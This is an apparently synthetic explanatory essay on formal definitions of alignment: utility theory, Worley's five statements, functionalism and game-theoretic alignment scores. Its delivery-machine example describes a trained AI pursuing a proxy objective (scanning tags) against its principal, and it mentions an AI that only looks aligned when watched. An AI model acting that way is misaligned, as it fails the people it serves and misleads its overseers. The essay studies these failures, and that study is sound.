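# Formal definitions of alignment between two agents, and how a shared objective could be measured

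## What does it mean to ask whether two agents are aligned?

In research on artificial intelligence, alignment is a relation between an agent that acts and another agent whose aims those actions ought to serve. The acting agent is usually a machine, and the aims usually belong to a person or an organisation. Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of alignment. Some compare how the two agents rank outcomes, or the numbers that represent their goals. Others are based on behaviour, internal states, or how two agents come to an agreement. The definitions share a small vocabulary, most of it from decision theory (the study of how preferences and beliefs bear on choice) and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards).

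The word "agent" has a broad meaning here. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. A person, a firm or a program can be an agent in this sense, and calling it one doesn't imply that it is conscious.

H is the agent whose objective sets the standard, and A is the agent judged against it. Suppose H runs a parcel depot and A is a delivery machine. A parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or be lost, and H ranks these outcomes from best to worst in that order. When someone asks A about its goal, it outputs "I want parcels to arrive on time." H would say the same, but this doesn't settle whether A is aligned with H.

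### Statement, behaviour and objective

A's sentence is its stated goal, and a designer's description of what A is for would also count as one. A's behaviour is what it does, such as the roads it takes and the doors it stops at. Its functional objective is the objective that best accounts for its choices across situations, whatever A or its designer says. Any of the three can match H's while another does not.

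Suppose the depot trained A by rewarding it for each tag it scanned before the deadline. On the training streets, the tags hang on customers' doors, so a machine with the objective of scanning the tag in time makes the same deliveries at the same hours as one with the objective of delivering the parcel in time. The depot then sends A to a street where the tags hang at the kerb. If A's objective is to scan the tag, it scans from the road and drives off with the parcel still aboard. In that case, A's objective was never the same as H's, even though A still states the same goal as before and did what H wanted for months.

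*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent would score the same whether its objective was "reach a door" or "reach something red". An observer could tell the two objectives apart only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

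Two agents can also share an objective but behave differently because their beliefs differ. If A has exactly H's objective but an out-of-date map, it will drive to a bridge that closed last week and arrive late, whereas H would have taken another route. The philosopher Ned Block makes a related point in *Troubles with Functionalism* when he repeats an old objection to behaviourism, that wanting a goal cannot just be a disposition to do whatever leads to it, since the agent may not know what leads to it. A would still count as aligned under intent alignment, a looser notion that requires only that A try to do what H wants. A's stated objective can also be wrong even when its actual objective and behaviour match H's. If the manufacturer left in a line of text from an earlier model, "My goal is to save fuel", A might produce that line every morning and then deliver parcels just as H would, with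 the same objective.

Designers face a version of this split when they build a system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies so that the system can learn the task, and what the system actually does. The scan rule is one such proxy.

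Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what a training process optimised it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a person searched for a shape that keeps water in, but it has no goal, because it runs no search of its own. Some trained systems might run a search, scoring possible plans against an objective stored inside them, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "mesa-objective". They contrast this with the "behavioral objective", which a perfect method of inferring objectives would recover from the system's behaviour. The functional objective, as defined above, is closest to the behavioral objective.

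As Hubinger and colleagues point out, arguably anything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap. We can define an objective that scores 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. The cap maximises this score perfectly, but we learn nothing about the cap from that. So an objective is worth attributing to A only if it compresses A's choices, and in particular if it predicts what A will do on streets we didn't use to infer it. Whether the available data can ever single out such an objective is a separate problem.

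### Putting numbers on preferences

To compare two objectives, we need to write them down. A utility function does this by assigning higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers. Suppose H's utilities are 10 for on time, 6 for late and 0 for lost. If A could simply pick an outcome, only the order of these numbers would matter, so 10, 1 and 0 would represent H's preferences just as well.

A chooses a road without knowing whether a parcel will arrive on time, late or not at all. The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose half the parcels sent by the main road arrive on time and half arrive late, while 70% of those sent by a shortcut arrive on time and the rest are lost.

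| Numbers for on time, late, lost | Main road | Shortcut | Higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 8 | 7 | main road |
| 41, 25, 1 | 33 | 29 | main road |
| 10, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 7 | shortcut |

Multiplying H's original utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives 41, 25 and 1. This is a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding any constant. Such a transformation never changes which risky option has the higher expected utility. The numbers 10, 1 and 0 keep H's order but shrink the gap between late and lost, which reverses the choice of road.

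A ranking of the three outcomes therefore cannot supply the 6 for a late parcel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard procedure for finding such a number, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. An experimenter offers H a lottery (an option that yields outcomes with known probabilities) between the best outcome and the worst, and adjusts the odds until H is indifferent between the lottery and getting the middle outcome for certain. If H is indifferent between a parcel that is certain to be late and a 60% chance of on time with a 40% chance of lost, then late sits six tenths of the way up the scale from lost to on time.

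This procedure takes for granted that H values lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what has to be true of H's preferences for that to hold. Their theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries that one can build from a finite set of outcomes, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, H prefers one or is indifferent between them.
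- Transitivity: if H likes the main road at least as much as the shortcut, and the shortcut at least as much as the ferry, then H likes the main road at least as much as the ferry.
- Continuity: if late lies between on time and lost, some mixture of on time and lost is exactly as good to H as late.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their ranking alone. If H likes the main road at least as much as the shortcut, H must also like "main road on heads, parcel lost on tails" at least as much as "shortcut on heads, parcel lost on tails".

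If H's preferences meet all four conditions, they can be represented as maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Conversely, anyone who maximises the expected value of some utility function meets the four conditions. H doesn't need to calculate expected values or think in numbers for this representation to exist.

It matters for alignment that the theorem fixes each agent's scale separately. H and A might both have the utilities 10, 6 and 0, even if a lost parcel is a catastrophe to H and a mild nuisance to A. Each agent's preferences, taken alone, would look the same either way. Subtracting A's utilities from H's is therefore meaningless until somebody chooses a common scale, which the theorem does not provide.

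The conditions are also demanding, and people break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of a case from the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone will draw one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. One option pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34, and the other pays $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and nothing on ticket 1. Many of the same people now choose the option that pays $2,500.

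No utility function fits both choices. In each, the last 66 tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes, so they cancel. The first choice then implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. If H chooses like this, a definition that begins "let u be H's utility function" does not apply, because no such u exists. Many decision theorists still regard independence as a requirement of rationality. On that view, the theorem is more a standard for H's choices than a description of them.

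Whether H's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If H's preferences are just H's choices, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, they are automatically complete because H always picks something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better, and H may have no judgement about some pairs. The definition matters in practice for a machine that must follow H's preferences, since H may choose one road in a hurry but judge another better on reflection.

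In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, but a real driver has to guess the traffic. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that, under a longer list of conditions, an agent's preferences determine both a probability function for its beliefs and a utility function for its desires. The machine with the old map shows why it is useful to have both, because A's probabilities were inaccurate but its utilities were not the problem.

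Much of machine learning adopts this picture without argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that several standard training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

### Decisions in sequence

A delivery is a sequence of decisions, which reinforcement learning describes with a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey of the field, explains that the process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. This determines what the state must include. For the parcel machine, the state must include the time as well as A's location, because whether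 an arrival counts as on time depends on the clock.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each hour of driving and 10 for an on-time delivery. Its task is to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount that makes later ones count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two hours of driving followed by a delivery are worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A third hour of driving reduces the total to 4.58, even if the delivery is still on time.

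A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. For example, a driver's policy might be to take the main road nine times in ten when at a particular junction before five o'clock. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines an optimal policy as one with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from any starting state. This literature therefore describes an agent's behaviour with a policy and its aims with a reward function.

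The reward function belongs to the depot, which wrote it to reward scans, and training used it to shape A. Once training is over, as Hubinger and colleagues note, A's actions no longer depend on that function. Whether its choices on a new street still serve the function depends on A and cannot be determined by reading the depot's code.

### Three readings of "function"

People sometimes phrase the question as whether two agents agree "in function". This can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

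On one reading, H and A agree when they have the same input–output mapping, so given the same address, deadline and traffic, they take the same road. Behaviourists held a similar view of the mind. Block describes it as the view that to desire something is for a set of conditionals to be true of you, each of the form "if you receive this input, you will produce that output".

Under another definition, A and H agree when their choices serve the same objective, even if they take different roads. If A is a cargo bicycle and H drives a van, they should take different roads.

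The remaining reading comes from functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of its causal role, meaning its relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, and not because of what it is made of. Block's example is a drinks machine that charges ten cents and has two internal states. In state 1, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. Gears, chips or anything else could serve as state 2 if they stood in the same relations to the coins, the outputs and state 1. On this reading, H and A agree when they have internal states with matching causal roles.

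Two agents can map inputs to outputs identically even if their internal states play different causal roles. One delivery machine might work out its route from a map, while another looks up each turn in an enormous printed list. They could take the same turns on every trip, yet only the first has an internal state that works as an estimate of arrival time. It is safer to infer identical mappings from matching causal roles, because two machines that realise the same complete table of states and start in the same state will give the same outputs for the same inputs.

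The objective reading falls between these two and fits neither neatly. If two machines would make the same choices on every possible input, an objective inferred from choices alone cannot distinguish them. But nobody observes every possible input, and the kerbside tag example shows how much can remain unknown after a few months of matching deliveries.

Block thinks that even matching causal roles is too weak a condition for having a mind. He imagines a human-looking body run by a crew of little men in its head, each of whom carries out one entry in a table that describes you. The crew fills every causal role, yet one may still doubt that anybody is in pain when the body winces. For alignment, that doubt can mostly wait, because one can hand the robot a parcel and ask what objective its deliveries serve whether or not it feels anything.

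### Alignment in one direction

A can be aligned with H without H being aligned with A, although "aligned" in ordinary use suggests a mutual relation. Suppose A shares all of H's utilities for parcels but also prefers to recharge overnight in bay 3 rather than bay 4, while H is indifferent between the bays. If A runs the depot, H loses nothing by H's own standard. If H runs it and picks bays by coin toss, A ends up in bay 4 on about half the nights.

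## Is it enough that one agent ranks options as the other does?

The most literal definition of alignment would require A and H to have the same utility function. Gordon Worley, a writer on AI alignment, rejected that idea in an essay of early 2018 and worked through five statements of what alignment might mean instead. *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* (Worley, 2018) presents the essay as a rigorous statement that brings out the philosophical assumptions behind the phrase "aligned with human values". The essay belongs to a series of posts, *Formal Alignment*, which seeks a definition precise enough to verify mathematically whether a proposed method would achieve alignment, so small differences in wording matter.

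### Why not the same utility function?

Worley gives two reasons against requiring u_A = u_H, where u_A and u_H are the utility functions of A and H. First, H in his essay is humanity as a whole, and humanity's preferences may not be consistent enough for any u_H to exist. He treats humanity as a single agent for convenience, but grants that combining everyone's thoughts would probably require settling many basic questions of ethics. Second, even if u_H exists, A will probably have preferences about things that leave H indifferent, like the delivery machine that prefers bay 3. Worley's own example is a machine that can modify itself and has preferences about how its own workings are arranged, in ways that make no observable difference.

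Another reason is that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so an agent and its exact copy could fail the test just because two people wrote down their utilities on different scales.

Worley next considers requiring A to value every option x at least as much as H does, so that u_A(x) ≥ u_H(x). He objects that the two agents' utility scales are not comparable, and that even if they were, the condition would allow odd results. For example, suppose x is "kill 1 human" and y is "kill 10 humans", and A's utilities for them are 4 and 3 while H's are 2 and 1. Both agents prefer x to y, but A values y more than H values x, which Worley thinks could cause problems when reasoning about their joint utility.

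A simpler objection is that the condition does not constrain A's ranking. Suppose A's utilities for on time, late and lost are 11, 12 and 13. Each is higher than H's 10, 6 and 0, but A would rather lose the parcel than deliver it.

### Keeping H's order

Worley concludes that a definition should relate the order of A's preferences to the order of H's. In his prose, A must prefer x to y if H does, and A may prefer either one if H is indifferent between them. He then offers this as the formal version:

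Statement 1: A is aligned with H over a set of options X if, for all x and y in X, u_H(x) ≤ u_H(y) implies u_A(x) ≤ u_A(y).

The formula does not match the prose. If A assigns every outcome a utility of 5, then u_A(x) ≤ u_A(y) is true for every pair, so A satisfies Statement 1 even though it has no preference between delivering a parcel and losing it. The formula is also too strict about ties. If H is indifferent between bays 3 and 4, then u_H(bay 3) ≤ u_H(bay 4) and u_H(bay 4) ≤ u_H(bay 3) are both true. Statement 1 then requires both inequalities for A, so A must be indifferent too. This rules out the harmless extra preferences that were one of Worley's reasons for giving up on equal utility functions.

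We can fix this by making both inequalities strict, so that u_H(x) < u_H(y) implies u_A(x) < u_A(y). When H is indifferent between x and y, the condition doesn't constrain how A ranks them.

| Agent | On time, bay 3 | On time, bay 4 | Late | Lost | Statement 1 | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | | |
| A, indifferent to everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | holds | fails |
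| A, for whom late is as bad as lost | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | holds | fails |
| A, with a liking for bay 3 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 0 | fails | holds |

Statement 1 lets A ignore distinctions that H makes but forbids A to add any. The prose asks for the opposite.

The strict version also guarantees that if A picks an item with the highest utility for A from a menu of certain outcomes, that item is among the best on the menu by H's standard. If H strictly preferred another item y to A's pick x, then u_A(y) would be higher than u_A(x), and A would not have picked x. If the strict version fails for some pair, A might pick the one H likes less from a menu of just those two. Checking the condition requires only each agent's answers to questions of the form "which of these two would you rather have?", not numerical utilities.

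The guarantee covers only the options in X. If X contains only the outcomes that could occur on the depot's training streets, a machine whose objective is to scan tags can pass, because X does not include the outcome in which it scans the tag but keeps the parcel aboard.

### What changes under risk

Two agents that rank outcomes identically can still choose differently under risk, as the choice between the two roads showed. Let H's utilities for a parcel being on time, late and lost be 10, 9 and 0, and let A's be 10, 1 and 0. Both agents rank the outcomes in the same order, without ties, so Statement 1 and its strict version both hold. Suppose each agent must choose between a parcel that is certain to be late and one that has an even chance of being on time or lost. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to both agents. Certain lateness is worth 9 to H and 1 to A, so H accepts the late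 parcel and A gambles.

The two agents also disagree when the odds are uneven. If the chance of being on time is p, the gamble is worth 10p to either agent. H takes it only when p is above 0.9, while A takes it whenever p is above 0.1. At p = 0.2, A gives up an outcome worth 9 to H for a gamble worth 2 to H, even though both agents rank the outcomes in the same order.

To agree about every lottery, the two agents need utility functions that are positive affine transformations of each other:

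u_A(x) = a · u_H(x) + b, with a > 0.

This is sufficient, because such a transformation never changes a choice under risk. To see that it is necessary, suppose A and H both maximise expected utility and rank all lotteries the same way. Let B be H's best outcome and W be H's worst, and suppose H prefers B to W. For any outcome x, there is a probability p at which H is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. So

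u_H(x) = p · u_H(B) + (1 − p) · u_H(W).

Because A ranks lotteries as H does, A must be indifferent at the same p:

u_A(x) = p · u_A(B) + (1 − p) · u_A(W).

Solving the first equation for p and substituting it into the second gives

u_A(x) = u_A(W) + a · [u_H(x) − u_H(W)], where a = [u_A(B) − u_A(W)] / [u_H(B) − u_H(W)].

The number a is the same for every x, and it is positive because A also prefers B to W. The constant b is u_A(W) − a · u_H(W).

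The proof also provides a test of whether two utility functions are equivalent. For each outcome between the best and the worst, an experimenter can use Ramsey's procedure to find the p at which each agent is indifferent. In the example, p for a late parcel is 0.9 for H and 0.1 for A, so their utility functions are not equivalent. With n outcomes and the same best and worst for both agents, there are n − 2 values of p to compare. This test requires more information than comparing rankings does.

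Once options involve risk, A also loses the freedom that the strict version gave it to have its own preferences where H is indifferent. The machine in the table with utilities of 11 for on time with bay 3, 10 for on time with bay 4, and 0 for lost shows why. Suppose it can choose between a certain on-time delivery with bay 4 and a gamble with a 95% chance of an on-time delivery with bay 3 and a 5% chance of losing the parcel. H values these options at 10 and 9.5, but A values them at 10 and 10.45, so A risks the parcel to get bay 3. If A's preference for bay 3 were weaker, it would accept only smaller risks, but it would accept some risk as long as it assigned bay 3 any higher utility than bay 4.

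A could keep the preference without making H worse off if it used it only to break exact ties in H's expected utility. That would violate the continuity condition, because no mixture of "on time, bay 3" and "lost" would be exactly as good to A as "on time, bay 4". Any chance of losing the parcel, however small, would make the mixture worse, and no chance at all would make it better. So no utility function could represent A's preferences. If A does maximise expected utility and H is not indifferent to everything, the strict version applied to all lotteries is equivalent to positive affine equivalence. Statement 1 applied to all lotteries gives the same result, except that a can also be zero, in which case A is indifferent to everything.

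Positive affine equivalence is therefore a good test of whether two utility functions are the same, though it doesn't show which agent cares more or whether their beliefs match. It also doesn't measure how close two different functions are. If H's utilities are 10, 9 and 0, a machine with utilities 10, 8.9 and 0 fails the test, and so does one with 10, 1 and 0, although the first machine would almost never choose differently from H.

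### Preferences without numbers

All of this assumes that the utility functions exist. Worley thinks that is probably too much to assume even of a superintelligent machine, since limited computing power would let it only approximate rationality, and definitely too much to assume of humanity. People who choose as in Allais's case are evidence for his claim about humans. His next version of the definition uses preference orderings without numerical utilities.

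Statement 2: A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X, whenever H finds y at least as good as x, A does too.

Worley assumes little about either ordering: each option must be at least as good as itself, and at least one option must be at least as good as some other. An agent can therefore leave some pairs of options unranked. If H has no view about whether the ferry is better or worse than the shortcut, Statement 2 lets A prefer either, but if H judges them equally good, A must too. A machine that finds everything equally good still satisfies Statement 2.

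The strict version, in which A strictly prefers y to x whenever H does, also carries over. It excludes the indifferent machine, but H's preferences may go in a circle. Suppose H strictly prefers the main road to the shortcut, the shortcut to the ferry, and the ferry to the main road. An A with transitive preferences cannot copy this circle, so it cannot satisfy the strict version. It can satisfy Statement 2, but only by being indifferent among all three. Neither formula specifies what A should do for a person with inconsistent preferences, so someone would first have to decide which of H's preferences count.

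*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than Worley's doubts about utility functions. It uses "preferentist" for an approach that treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, treats rationality as maximising preference satisfaction, and tries to align AI with those preferences. One objection is that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of values. For example, an ordering can record that H prefers a late parcel to a lost one, but not that H cares because of a promise to the customer. Statement 2 drops the utility function but still reduces H's values to an ordering.

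### Orderings of thoughts

Statement 2 also doesn't specify what X contains. In textbook problems, X is a short list such as "cooperate" and "defect". More generally, an agent might have preferences about actions, outcomes or beliefs, and Worley wants one kind of item that covers them all. He chooses thoughts, which he calls noemata, a term from phenomenology (the philosophical study of first-person experience) that he uses for the objects of conscious experience. He holds that every noema has some value to the agent who thinks it, even if the agent is indifferent between most of them. A "choice relation" orders an agent's noemata by weak preference (preferring one or being indifferent).

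**Statement 3.** A is aligned with H over a set of noemata X if, for all x and y in X, A's choice relation ranks y at least as high as x whenever H's does.

Worley himself points out the flaw that A and H have no common X to rank, since A cannot have H's own thought of a late parcel. In another version of the argument, he considers limiting the definition to thoughts that two agents share, but since they share none, every agent would count as aligned with every other.

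But A can have thoughts about H's thoughts. Worley calls these thoughts A's model of H and compares A's preferences with that model in the next statement.

Statement 4: A is aligned with H if, for all x and y in A's model of H's thoughts, A ranks y at least as high as x whenever A's model has H ranking y at least as high as x.

He sees two weaknesses in this condition. A could satisfy it trivially by having a very crude model of H. H, who is the one who wants alignment, also cannot verify that the condition holds, because A's model and preferences are both inside A. His last statement therefore adds a condition on H's side.

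Statement 5: A is aligned with H if Statement 4's condition holds and H ranks y at least as high as x whenever A does so in H's model of A.

Worley considers but rejects keeping only the condition on H's side, because A could then merely look aligned whenever H was watching. Informally, he says that A must learn H's values and H must know enough about A to believe that A shares them. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a simpler explanation, he replied that the aim was more than "make nice AI", since people must also be able to believe that the AI is nice.

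Worley connects the condition on A to research on value learning and the condition on H to research on verification. He thinks a third task is neglected, describing humanity's values well enough to judge a machine against them.

### Two false models

Both conditions of Statement 5 can hold when A and H want opposite things. Suppose A can either deliver the parcel without scanning the tag, or scan the tag and drive off with the parcel. H prefers the delivery, but A prefers the scan because of how the depot trained it. A also models H as preferring the scan, since its training rewards came from scans. H models A as preferring the delivery, because H has heard A state that goal every morning.

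| Whose ranking | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|
| H's actual ranking | delivery |
| H's model of A | delivery |
| A's actual ranking | scan |
| A's model of H | scan |

The conditions on both sides hold, because A's ranking agrees with A's model of H and H's ranking agrees with H's model of A. A is therefore aligned under Statement 5, even though the parcel is still on the van.

This can happen because each condition compares an agent's preferences with a model inside the same agent, so neither connects A's preferences to H's. Statement 5 doesn't require H to have a model of A. If H has no beliefs about what A prefers, H's condition never applies and so is never broken, even though Worley's explanation says H must know enough about A.

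We can repair the definition by requiring both models to be accurate, so that A's model of H ranks each pair of options as H does, and H's model of A ranks each pair as A does. Statement 2 then follows. If H finds y at least as good as x, A's model of H ranks them the same way, so by the condition on A's side, A also finds y at least as good as x. Conversely, if A finds y at least as good as x, H's model of A ranks them the same way, so by the condition on H's side, H agrees. When both agents' preferences are complete, this converse is equivalent to the strict version, which says that if H strictly prefers x to y, so does A. If H strictly prefers x, then H does not find y at least as good as x, so A cannot either, and A must strictly prefer x.

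If the models are accurate, Statement 5 requires A to rank everything exactly as H does, including ties. The accuracy of H's model of A is enough to rule out the indifferent machine, which Statements 1 and 2 could not. But even the repaired definition covers risk only if the options include lotteries.

Worley comes close to this repair when he describes Statement 3 as the special case of Statement 5 in which the agents' noemata are mutually known, but he does not require mutual knowledge. If he did, someone would need evidence from outside A's model of H to check that model against H, and likewise for H's model of A. They would also need to pair A's thoughts with H's, which is hard when the two agents have different concepts. As Worley writes Statement 5, both conditions range over H's thoughts, as though someone had already done the pairing.

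### Does A have to be conscious?

Statements 3 to 5 are about literal thoughts. Worley holds that any AI worthy of the name, as opposed to a mere computer program, will be phenomenally conscious. Researchers who study consciousness in AI commonly explain phenomenal consciousness as there being "something it is like" to be the entity. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes that explanation from a paper that concluded that no AI systems of the time were conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building some that met its indicators of consciousness.

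Worley defines phenomenal consciousness by structure. A thing is "cybernetic" if it has feedback about itself, like a steam engine with a governor that adjusts the throttle, and phenomenally conscious if it also has feedback about that feedback. He argues that adding a second governor to limit how fast the first one moves would be enough to make the steam engine conscious.

Many early readers objected to this premise, since an AI without consciousness might also need aligning. Worley replied with an estimate of how large such a machine would have to be. He assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and treats each sentence as a separate situation. Combining these in threes gives 10¹²⁰ situations, and he allows one minute of training for each. Computers that could finish this training in ten years would fill more than 10⁹⁰ Earths. He concludes that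 any practical machine with general intelligence will be conscious.

The estimate is weak because it depends on the assumption that a machine without consciousness cannot model the world and so needs a separate subsystem for every situation. A machine that generalises across situations would not need them. The readers' dispute was about whether such a machine would also have to be conscious. It might well be conscious under Worley's definition, but only in the sense that a steam engine with two governors is conscious.

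Worley's second reply was that something without consciousness has no values and so cannot be aligned at all. A crowbar cannot notice whether someone is opening a crate or breaking into a building. A crowbar with a small computer might refuse in the cases its makers had foreseen, but Worley would not call it aligned, because it might do anything in a new case.

Later in 2018 he recast the premise as a working assumption. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) argues that researchers should risk neglecting a method that would have worked rather than risk relying on one that unexpectedly fails. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can deal with many domains.) In *RFC*, a draft he posted for comment, he applies this policy to the question of whether AGI has a mind. He concedes that the policy seems to favour assuming it has none, since methods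 that work on algorithms and behaviour should work either way, while methods that engage with a mind fail if there isn't one.

He nonetheless takes the other side, because he expects the safer-looking methods to fail. Behavioural methods optimise a measure of good behaviour, and a measure tends to diverge from what it was supposed to measure when it is optimised. He expects algorithmic methods to be too complex for people to get right, as hand-written symbolic AI was. That leaves methods that work on a machine's understanding and values, which he thinks require a mind.

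One reader replied that no known alignment idea applies only to machines with minds, and that the two papers Worley cited as examples do not require a machine to have a mind. The reader's example was a computer built in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The computer searches through small starting patterns for one that will produce exactly 100 gliders (small moving shapes), then replaces itself with that pattern. We can describe it as having an ontology, in which the world is an infinite grid of cells, and as valuing 100 gliders, without supposing that it has a mind.

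Worley answered that this confuses our interpretation of a program with what the program has. He argued that a loop that counts the letter "a" in a file has a purpose when we describe it, but cannot express that purpose to itself. The reader replied that the cited papers use "ontology" and "values" as suggestive names for mathematics, so they are no evidence that methods requiring a mind are possible. Worley conceded that he should perhaps do more to show that such methods are feasible. He also agreed with another commenter that his conclusion depends on these methods being more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

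For defining alignment, the first reader has the stronger argument. The glider machine's choices rank its options, and we can compare that ranking with H's whether or not the machine experiences anything. Statements 1 and 2 require only this comparison. Statements 3 to 5 would keep the same logical form if "noemata" meant any internal representations of the options, and the counterexample to Statement 5 would still apply.

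Worley later moved away from this formalism. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment* he calls formalised phenomenology useful, but now takes the central point to be that human values are rooted in valence (roughly, how good or bad an experience feels). Worley (2020) ended the series with a research plan, *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, in which he argues that alignment depends on human values and that people are still confused about what those are. He had turned to the task he called neglected in 2018, describing the values against which anyone would judge A.

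## How can alignment be scored when two agents act in the same game?

Positive affine equivalence is a yes-or-no test, and it leaves out how much each agent's choices affect the other. If H and A share a loading bay, how H's morning goes depends partly on what A does there. Game theory models such a situation as a game, defined by the players, the strategies each can choose, and the payoff each gets from every combination of strategies.

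Common-payoff and constant-sum games lie at opposite ends of a scale of alignment. In a common-payoff game, both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so whatever helps one helps the other. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player gains only if the other loses. In matching pennies, which is a constant-sum game, H and A each show one side of a coin. H wins a penny from A if the sides match, and A wins a penny from H if they differ.

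In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to interpolate between these extremes. Given any table of payoffs for two players, what else would we need to know to compute a number for how aligned they are? He suggested some requirements:

- The score has a fixed range, with constant-sum games at the bottom and common-payoff games at the top.
- It probably depends on the strategies the players use, since one table can contain both shared and opposed incentives.
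- It can differ by direction. If A always cooperates with an H who always takes advantage, A seems aligned with H but H does not seem aligned with A.
- It stays the same if someone applies a positive affine transformation to one player's payoffs and leaves the other's alone.

### Three scores for a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose H and A are two drivers who share a loading bay. Each can clear it after loading (cooperate) or leave crates behind to save time (defect). In each cell of the payoff table, H's payoff comes first.

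| | A cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| H cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| H defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

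*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares some failures of AI assistants to this game. An assistant may ask too many clarifying questions, or write out long reasoning for a user who wants a short answer, because maximising the model's reward does not always maximise the user's welfare. The comparison requires payoffs for both the assistant and the user.

One candidate for Turner's number is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four cells. Each player's average payoff is 2.25. The products of H's and A's deviations from that average, one for each cell, sum to −10.25. Each player's squared deviations sum to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25 / 14.75, or about −0.69.

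Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, proposed a coefficient that compares what A did for H with the best and worst A could have done. If H plays h and A plays a, A's alignment with H is

[u_H(h, a) − min u_H(h, a′)] / [max u_H(h, a′) − min u_H(h, a′)],

where the minimum and maximum range over every strategy a′ that A could have played against h. If H cooperates, A can give H either 3 or 0, so A scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If H defects, A can give H either 5 or 1, and A's scores are again 1 and 0. An A that cooperates with probability q scores q, whatever H does.

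The third score comes from *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a write-up of research that Turner supervised. It starts from two inequalities:

actual total payoff ≤ best possible total ≤ sum of each player's own best payoff.

If H and A both defect, these numbers are 2, 6 and 10. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* attributes the gap between 2 and 6 to poor coordination, since the players could have reached 6, and the gap between 6 and 10 to misalignment, since reaching 10 would require each to exploit the other at the same time. The score is the best possible total minus the sum of the individual bests, here 6 − 10 = −4. It reaches its maximum of 0 when a single outcome is best for everyone.

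| Score | Original game | A's payoffs multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Kosoy's coefficient, A cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Kosoy's coefficient, A defects | 0 | 0 |
| Best total minus sum of individual bests | −4 | −5 |

Multiplying A's payoffs by ten doesn't change any choice A would make, but it changes the last score. The highest total payoff is now 50, when H cooperates and A defects, and the agents' highest individual payoffs sum to 55. The score adds H's payoffs to A's, which assumes a common scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide.

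The size of the payoffs can also cause games with different levels of conflict to get the same score. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* gives a score of −2 to both matching pennies and a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs than ours, although only matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. The write-up attributes this to arbitrary choices of reward size, and explicitly does not claim to have found the one true alignment metric.

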